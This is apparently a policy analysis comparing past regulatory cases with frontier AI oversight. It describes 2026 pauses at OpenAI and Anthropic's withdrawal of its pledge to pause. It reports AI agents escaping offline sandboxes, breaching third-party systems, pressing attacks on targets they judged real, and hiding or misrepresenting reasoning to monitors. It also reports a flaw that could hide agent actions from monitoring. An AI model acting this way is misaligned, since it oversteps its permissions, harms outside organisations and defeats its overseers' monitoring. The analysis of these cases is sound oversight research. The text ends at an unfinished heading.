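Regulators in other industries have spent decades making demands that rich companies had strong reasons to resist. The five cases below are famous, not a random sample, and some of the violations were discovered only by luck. The cases can therefore show how a law works or fails, but not how often it does either.

### American nuclear power

Anyone who wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. The builders were rich and experienced. Large electric utilities bought most of their reactors from Westinghouse and General Electric. After 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades.

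By then reactors had become very expensive. Plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). The minimum construction time rose from four years to eight by the mid-1970s, and most reactors took longer.

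American nuclear plants became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 107 plants and found that costs rose about 2.15-fold each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Only two projects started between the 1990s and 2020. The owners of one, in South Carolina, abandoned it after spending $9 billion. The other, two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, began in 2009 with an expected cost of $14 billion, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. It was finished in 2024, and WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* puts the total at nearly $35 billion.

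Much of the trouble came from rules that changed during construction. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants. Builders then had to tear out finished work, redesign it and document every step, on sites with up to 5,000 workers. A 1980 study of those workers found that they lost nearly 75% of their hours to missing materials, overcrowding, rework and similar problems.

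Analysts disagree about how much of the cost increase was due to regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* points to two sudden jumps. One followed a 1971 court ruling that reactors needed full environmental reviews, after which plants took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. The other followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reactors under construction at the time had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

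McMahon's *3 reasons nuclear power plants are more expensive in the west* describes an MIT report that attributes the cost gap between Western and Asian nuclear plants mainly to project design and construction management. Plants cost $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea and China, and more than $8,000 in the West.

Eash-Gates and colleagues offer the most careful estimate, but it covers only the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site. Another 30% came from redesigns made for several reasons, including safety. The Institute for Progress goes further than the study by applying the 30% figure to whole plants, although the containment building's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's total. Regulation was clearly a major cause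 of rising plant costs, but nobody has established its share.

However much regulation contributed, this is the clearest case of it helping to stop a rich industry, even though Congress never voted to stop it. Much of the damage came from delay, because a utility pays interest for a decade before it sells any electricity.

A frontier AI developer is in a very different position from a nuclear utility. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. A utility that gave up on a reactor could also build a coal or gas plant and sell the same electricity, whereas a laboratory that gives up on a frontier model has no comparable substitute.

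The government is now loosening nuclear licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on licenses within 18 months. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* also reports that the Departments of Energy and Defense can now authorize reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC, partly to power AI data centers. New hearing rules with strict deadlines apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that an NRC commissioner told Congress the agency is losing its most experienced staff. A licensing system can therefore hold back an industry for forty years and still weaken once the government badly wants the product.

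### Volkswagen's diesel engines

American law limits how much cars may emit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. Carmakers have to show that their models comply before they sell them. Volkswagen had the resources to comply. It spent about €9.5 billion on research and development in 2012, more than any other company in the world, according to DW's *VW world R&D leader* (2013). It still ranked first in 2014 in the European Commission's *The 2015 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (2015).

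The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits. When they realized that they couldn't meet the limits and also make a car that enough people would buy, they wrote software to recognize the official test, which followed a published pattern of speeds on laboratory rollers. The software turned the emissions controls fully on when it detected that pattern and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

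The engineers kept improving the deception. In 2014 they made the software also check the steering wheel's angle to help it detect when a car was being tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in cars it had already sold and told regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

Outsiders uncovered the scheme. Researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars with portable measuring equipment and published the discrepancy in March 2014. California's air regulator then questioned Volkswagen for 18 months, while the company's employees supplied data that made the problem look like an innocent fault.

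Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States and, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*, over 11 million worldwide. The main American settlements and penalties came to $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car sold there. Euronews (2025) puts the worldwide total at more than €33 billion, roughly two months of Volkswagen's 2014 revenue. That is far more than the penalties any AI law allows, yet Volkswagen is still Europe's largest carmaker.

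Volkswagen had already paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle an earlier federal complaint about devices that switched off pollution controls. The penalty was probably too small to deter the company much.

Individuals also faced prison, but the prosecutions were slow. American prosecutors charged six executives and employees in January 2017. A German court convicted four former managers in 2025, but they have appealed. *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, describes the opening of another trial in November 2026, with six defendants and hearings planned until December 2028. Severe penalties don't deter people who expect to escape detection, and these engineers had good reason to think the official test would never catch them.

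The case shows that a skilled team isn't always a safe one. Volkswagen's engineers understood the rule, the test and the pollution very well. Some later said they had warned their superiors about the legal risks. Managers decided how to use the engineers' skill, and that skill made the violation harder to detect.

An AI developer could also do well on a published test without cheating, even if its model isn't safe. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, looked much closer to the frontier on tests DeepSeek selected than on the US government's.

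The biggest difference between the Volkswagen case and AI is that anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust. Outsiders have no such access to a model its developer has never released, and there is no agreed unit of dangerousness comparable to grams of NOx per mile. The American settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating. An AI regulator could require similar tests only if it had access to the models.

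### The Soviet germ weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, ratified it and broke it on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, including many of the country's best biologists. They worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

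Soviet leaders seem to have kept their biological weapons program mainly because they suspected that the United States was secretly continuing its own, which President Nixon had ended in 1969, and because they had little fear of getting caught. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Western officials couldn't prove otherwise.

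Insiders finally exposed the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. His account gave Britain and the United States grounds to press for visits, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts were evasive, but the visitors saw enough to strengthen their suspicions. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

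A whole industry of germ weapons stayed hidden behind a plausible civilian purpose, which weakens Koonin's argument that germ weapons are easier to police than AI because they leave traces. Orders for dangerous DNA may leave traces today, but a fermenter for anthrax looks much like one for vaccines and fits inside an ordinary factory. AI is easier to regulate in this respect, because a frontier data center is hard to hide.

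But the case also shows that a rule has little force when the state itself breaks it. Nobody could subpoena the Soviet Ministry of Defense, or a secret government AI project, the way California can subpoena OpenAI.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein most strains of HIV use to enter cells. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019.

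Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using such embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no serious penalty. He was well trained and had founded biotechnology companies, but his project was tiny compared with the world's leading genetics institutes. CRISPR, the editing tool, is cheap, and fertility clinics everywhere know how to implant an embryo. The editing was also poor, and the changes didn't match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV.

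The leading institutes could have produced gene-edited babies before He Jiankui did, and probably done it better. They held back because many of their scientists thought it was wrong or premature, and because they depended on funders, journals, hospitals and regulators that would have punished them. In the United States, Congress had since 2015 barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of edited embryos. He Jiankui wanted to be first and expected to become famous for it.

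The checks that should have stopped He Jiankui were weak. A Chinese court found that he had forged the ethics approval. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none stopped him. In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practicing medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

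In this case, the least cautious team, rather than the ablest, decided what got built, because the technique was cheap enough for almost anyone in the field to use. Frontier AI isn't that cheap yet, though any given capability gets cheaper to build as methods improve.

The biggest difference between this case and AI is how much harm one violation can do. He Jiankui's gene editing put three children at risk. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. A rule that every laboratory but one obeys is therefore a fairly good result in genetics but might be a disaster in AI.

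### Google and the European Commission

Google is the only one of these developers that also builds frontier AI. EU law requires it to treat rival services fairly in its search results, and it has been in disputes with the European Commission about that for 16 years.

*The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the EU's dispute with Google over displaying its own services more prominently than others. The European Commission opened a case in 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its shopping service. Google appealed and lost. The EU then explicitly banned the practice in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for the largest online platforms. In March 2024 the Commission began investigating whether Google was breaking that ban too.

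On 23 July 2026 the European Commission decided that Google had breached the Digital Markets Act. In *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), it announced fines of €460 million over Google's search results and €430 million for preventing app developers from freely directing customers to cheaper offers outside its Play store. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that the search decision names nine Google services, including a solitaire game.

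Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the two fines together cost it less than a day's revenue. Khaleej Times' *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* (2026) puts the Commission's competition penalties against Google at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, or about 11 days of revenue at the 2025 rate. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would be about 40 times the two fines combined. The search fine was a fifth of the 2017 fine, although it covered a much shorter period.

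The European Commission's 2017 fine led Google to change how it displayed shopping results, but the fine alone did not stop Google from favoring its own services. Nine years later, the Commission found that Google was still doing so, including in shopping.

The orders attached to the fines look more effective. They gave Google 60 days to comply, and Google had already started testing new ways of presenting shopping, hotel and flight results. The Commission called the search changes "substantial progress towards compliance", according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, complained that the company was having to remove features that Europeans love. Paying a fine wouldn't require that, so Google probably minds the product changes most.

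Politics limits how hard the Commission can push. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European action against American technology companies, and Kirkwood cites a senior State Department official who blamed the DMA for "90% of the problems" in trade talks. Henna Virkkunen, who signed the search decision, is also the commissioner responsible for questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, under the AI Act.

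The main difference from AI is how quickly the products change. Google's search page still ranks websites much as it did in 2010, so an order that arrives after 16 years can still have an effect. A frontier model is out of date within a year, so an order about GPT-5.6 that took even three years would arrive long after OpenAI had replaced the model.

### What made the difference

The cases differ in four features that seem to matter:

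| Case | Could outsiders see the work? | Who checked it? | Could the authority block or change the product? | Who could do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Yes | Inspectors, often on site | Yes, before it operated | A few reactor makers and dozens of utilities |
| Volkswagen | Only once the cars were on the road | Regulators, using a predictable test | Yes, before sale | Large carmakers |
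| Biopreparat | Hardly | Nobody until 1991 | No | A few states |
| He Jiankui | No | An ethics committee, on paper | No | Many laboratories and clinics |
| Google | Yes, on any search page | The Commission | Yes, but only after years of litigation | One company |

A small number of companies makes a regulator's job easier, but the regulator still has to inspect them and have power over them. Only a few states could have run something like Biopreparat, and Google has no real rival in European search, yet having few actors clearly wasn't enough in either case.

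Inspection isn't enough either if the developer can predict it. Volkswagen could predict the official tests and passed every one for years. The NRC's inspectors were harder to fool because, from the late 1970s, some of them worked at the construction sites and watched the concrete being poured.

A regulator's power over the product seems to matter more than the size of its fines. A utility couldn't run an unlicensed reactor just by paying a penalty. Google could pay its fines and carry on, and it changed its conduct most when the Commission was about to order specific changes. Volkswagen is a partial exception because its penalties were huge and it did stop, but it had also lost permission to sell the cars.

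Frontier AI has some of these features. The developers are few and their data centers are easy to find. However, AI Impacts warns that a data center training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. No American or European law puts permanent inspectors in these data centers or lets an authority halt the training. The law currently treats frontier AI developers more like Volkswagen and Google than like nuclear plant operators. Governments could change that, because reactors were easy to control partly for physical reasons and partly because of legal choices.

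### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued more broadly in a 2022 essay that the world has slowed or left undeveloped many valuable technologies, which people forget when they say AI is too valuable for anyone to stop. Her examples include human cloning, editing the human germline (the genes people pass on to their children) and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming).

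Her colleagues then looked for cases of what AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* calls a resisted temptation, in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three:

- Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most research, even small experiments.
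- Several countries have banned or discouraged nuclear power, in some cases at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year.
- Drug companies could have tested Covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran such a trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts credits social norms, especially when regulation backs them up. Regulators also have a personal reason for caution, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good. Slow deployment then holds back development, since a technology that nobody uses doesn't get cheaper or safer.

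These are good counterexamples to the claim that valuable technology always gets built. Their main weakness, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, so no company could charge for it. Pfizer wouldn't have earned a trillion dollars by finishing a month earlier. AI developers can charge for their product, and Anthropic's spending commitments suggest it expects to earn a great deal.

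A more serious objection is that few of these technologies promised a decisive advantage to whoever developed them first. A country that is ten years late in building reactors can buy them from somebody else, but being that late to very powerful AI might leave it at a rival's mercy. Verfassungsblog describes this concern about military and economic competition as a common reason scholars have paid little attention to proposals for containing advanced AI.

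The history of weapons mostly supports the objection, since states have shown restraint most readily where they had least to lose. The Soviet Union kept its germ weapons because it thought they might matter in a war and feared that America had them. Nixon gave up America's, but this did little to weaken its military, since it still had nuclear weapons.

Grace answers that winning the race to build an AI is worth nothing if the AI kills the winner. That is right if the developers believe it. But a laboratory that puts the risk at 10%, or trusts its own team more than its rivals', may still want to go first, and the racing models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan show how it could convince itself to do so. The objection is therefore strong against relying on voluntary restraint, or on a worldwide ban without inspections. It is much weaker against a law that makes every laboratory in one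 country take the same precautions, provided that those precautions delay the laboratories by less than the country's lead.

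## What developers do without legal compulsion: pauses and safety failures

In the racing models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, a laboratory that slows down alone usually loses ground to its rivals. Yet OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work three times in 2026 without any law requiring it to. These pauses are the best evidence so far on whether rich laboratories would build advanced AI regardless of the safety work.

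### OpenAI's three pauses

| Announced or begun | What stopped | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Not stated |
| August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
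| September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | An agent reached the internet during training | Until 1 October |

The July pause was the smallest. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had given the model to a limited number of its own staff and seen new kinds of failure. It suspended access and used the failures to design better tests.

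The August pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training at which a model learns by trial and error and the source of many recent gains in ability. On 7 August OpenAI decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while staff secured the research systems. The largest planned run was still on hold, and much of the other work on Astra had to wait until it met the new security standard. Smaller training runs continued.

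The new safeguards failed their first serious test a month later, on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline got limited internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed this couldn't happen. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all similar work on its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and intends to do so until it trusts its safeguards more.

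Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and NDTV Profit reports that staff didn't end the run until two and a half hours after the alert. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, they should have paused it after 30 minutes unless they could show the alert was false.

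The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. On the Institute for Progress' scale, halving a laboratory's compute sets it back a little over three months, so losing 25 days of research is equivalent to having about 16% less compute. This comparison is rough because some work continued and the largest run was on hold for longer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's statement that pausing hurt its competitive position.

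So a rich laboratory will sometimes stop for safety, but it is less clear that one will stop for long. OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended, and it paused for problems that it thought it could fix in weeks. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by October. The company also had its own reasons to stop agents that could break into its systems. It faced some legal pressure too, since state attorneys general had begun asking about the Hugging Face attack in August.

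These pauses are also compatible with Gan's model, in which a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay if the delay removes at least 8.3% of the total hazard. A short pause to fix a serious security hole could easily meet that requirement. A laboratory would be less willing to pause over a danger that nobody knows how to fix, because the pause would have no obvious end.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

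Anthropic had promised to stop in that harder case. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the precautions in place before reaching the next level.

It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

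- The capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Better studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
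- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

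The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions.

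Anthropic's first reason is the most persuasive, because if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a line, a promise to stop there is hard to keep and even harder for outsiders to check. But ambiguity is a reason to choose a better trigger or to stop when in doubt, and Anthropic says it did apply precautions in doubtful cases. The other reasons explain why it gave up the promise to stop. They amount to saying that it might have had to stop when its rivals would not.

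Anthropic met its third level of precautions in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, and it explicitly changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. Its promise to stop therefore lasted while it was inexpensive to keep, but such a promise protects people mainly when stopping is expensive.

California's SB 53 had taken effect the month before, but it wouldn't have prevented the change because it lets developers weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic also uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties.

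On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. OpenAI had lost control of its agents more spectacularly, so it had more to repair. Even so, it paused while its closest competitor carried on, which Anthropic's argument about competition suggests a company shouldn't do.

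OpenAI had already allowed for competition in its 2025 safety framework. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither company is now unconditionally committed to stopping.

### Whether stopping alone helps the least careful

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pledge was that if careful developers pause and others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as adding that this could make the world less safe. The same logic applies in the two-team race, where a safety rule that binds only the leader lets a less careful rival win.

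Whether the argument works depends on who is ahead and by how much. A developer with a large lead can use some of it for safety work and stay in first place, which is why Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions* put so much weight on a long lead. The argument is stronger for a company level with a reckless competitor and weakest for one that is setting the pace, as critics say Anthropic is.

They made the accusation in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized the statement and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers argue that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the physicist Max Tegmark, who signed,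 accuses Anthropic of "driving the race" and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* adds that Anthropic has pushed AI-driven research more aggressively than any other company by concentrating on programming ability.

Anthropic can't easily claim that it is only keeping up with its rivals. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in late November. It could answer that a lead of months is too short to allow a pause, especially if rivals would use the pause to catch up. Nobody outside the laboratories can say exactly how long the lead is.

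Other parts of the statement are less fair. It accuses Anthropic of "quietly" weakening its pledges, but the company explained the February change in a long public post. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports the Center's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Anthropic publicly supported the final form of SB 53, though it could still have tried to weaken the bills. The more than 1,000 signers also disagree about the remedy. Some want AI development to stop, and others want it to go faster. One signer, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

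Anthropic's history weakens its claim that acting alone achieves little. Within months of Anthropic adopting its first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and legislators in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic then urged other laboratories to do the same. Rivals do copy careful behavior when it requires little sacrifice, but there is no sign yet that they copy pauses, and Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing.

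Lack of money doesn't explain the reluctance to pause. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, while its compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Leaving all of that equipment idle for a month would waste about $3.3 billion, or 4% of the money raised. Anthropic's investors may be a bigger obstacle. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) relays a report that some of them wanted chief executive Dario Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, though another investor defended the warnings as credible.

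### Safety failures at the most skilled laboratories

Models from four of the five largest developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) have broken into other organizations' systems. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta had this failure with the team that Mark Zuckerberg had recently recruited.

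Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review of its past hacking tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorized access to real organizations. An outside partner ran the tests. Everyone involved believed the test machines were offline, and Claude's instructions said they were, but a configuration error had left the machines connected.

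Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many records as in the original review. According to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), it found four tests in which a model had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner. The larger search added little, which suggests that the original review had covered the right records. The problem may still be large, because a single run can do a lot of damage.

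The configuration error explains how the models got out, but not what they did next. In one incident, a model continued its attack after concluding that the target was probably real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, and to the models' tendency to reason their way to convenient conclusions and their willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, which testers must do to measure what a model is capable of. But Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate British government test, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

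OpenAI's skill at building models helped with the repairs. During the September pause, it had teams of its own agents attack its defenses. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access, as well as a flaw in a data compression tool that many other companies use. A less capable developer couldn't have tested its systems so thoroughly, but its models would also have been easier to contain.

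### Understanding, resources or will

These failures could have happened because developers did not understand the danger, lacked the means to prevent it, or did not care enough to do so. The evidence suggests that the causes differed over time.

Before July, OpenAI monitored its internal deployments and its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not every run in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. When it replayed the attack with the new system, an alert went out about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test, since the engineers already knew about the attack. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have caught the escape with methods it was close to having.

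OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it watches. That is substantial, but a company with well over a million advanced chips could have run the monitoring in June, so resources were not the limit. OpenAI had misjudged which work was dangerous, and it hadn't given the rest enough priority to monitor it. An outsider can't easily separate the misjudgment from the low priority, because people look less carefully for risks that would be expensive to find.

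Anthropic's configuration error was also an ordinary mistake, because checking whether a computer is connected to the internet doesn't require understanding machine intelligence.

Anthropic had described both model faults in safety documents for earlier models, so its staff knew about them and still couldn't remove them. OpenAI's July tests missed failures that appeared only when people used the model for long tasks. Monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning can also fail. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is doing, although OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions.

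No single company could have fixed these problems quickly, however much money or goodwill it had. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* during the September pause, three days before it resumed training. In it, the company concedes that a safety case as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants is still a goal, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

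A company's will matters most when it faces a danger it can't yet remove. It can wait for better methods, or continue with more monitoring and accept the remaining risk. So far both companies have mostly continued.

### Why the most open company can look worst

Counting the incidents each company admits is a bad way to rank companies by safety, because the count depends on how hard a company looked and how much it chose to publish, as well as on how many incidents happened. Suppose one company has four incidents and finds and publishes them all, while another has 20, finds two and publishes one. The second company has five times as many incidents but appears four times safer by its published count.

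The real figures have this problem, since a laboratory that searched no records would report no incidents. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made a public disclosure, and it might otherwise never have found its three incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. That number can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the two companies searched different records and "unauthorized activity" may include events much less serious than a break-in.

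Publishing incidents can also hurt an honest company, as it did when California used OpenAI's own count against it. If that discourages other companies from looking for incidents, the public will get fewer reports even though the laboratories are no safer.

Outsiders could correct the bias by searching every company the same way. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, did some of this in a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

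OpenAI has since agreed to let staff from four outside groups work as "embedded assessors". Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports complaints that this falls well short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

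Outside AI safety organizations may not be fully independent either. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic's leaders provide most of these organizations' funding, which discourages them from criticizing the company. If so, the organizations' relative silence isn't good evidence that Anthropic is safer than its competitors.

### What employees think of the unreleased models

Employees can see safety problems in unreleased models that outsiders can't. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. In tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain, and some have hidden their reasoning or given their monitors a misleading version of it. Some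 sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and researchers feared executives would put profits first. These insiders were well placed to judge whether executives were willing to address those risks.

The sources are anonymous, though, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people also can't show what "many" of several thousand believe. Anthropic's alignment lead gave a similar warning under his own name in September, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He had less to gain from exaggerating, because he was warning about his own employer's work.

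The companies' replies to Mills didn't contradict the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, so it too has given up some time voluntarily.

Some employees have discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, and a company could still use the models to speed up its own research. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, because one of the two models involved had never been released.

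## How rules would differ if compute decides, or if the team does

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. They included some that advanced the frontier. He credited better methods with much of the recent improvement in AI, though he still considers compute essential. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws therefore misses some very capable models. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules.

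Legislators could lower the threshold, regulate developers instead of models, or test whether a developer is competent to handle what it builds. The right choice depends on whether compute, skill at building models, or skill at safety matters most.

### If compute decides

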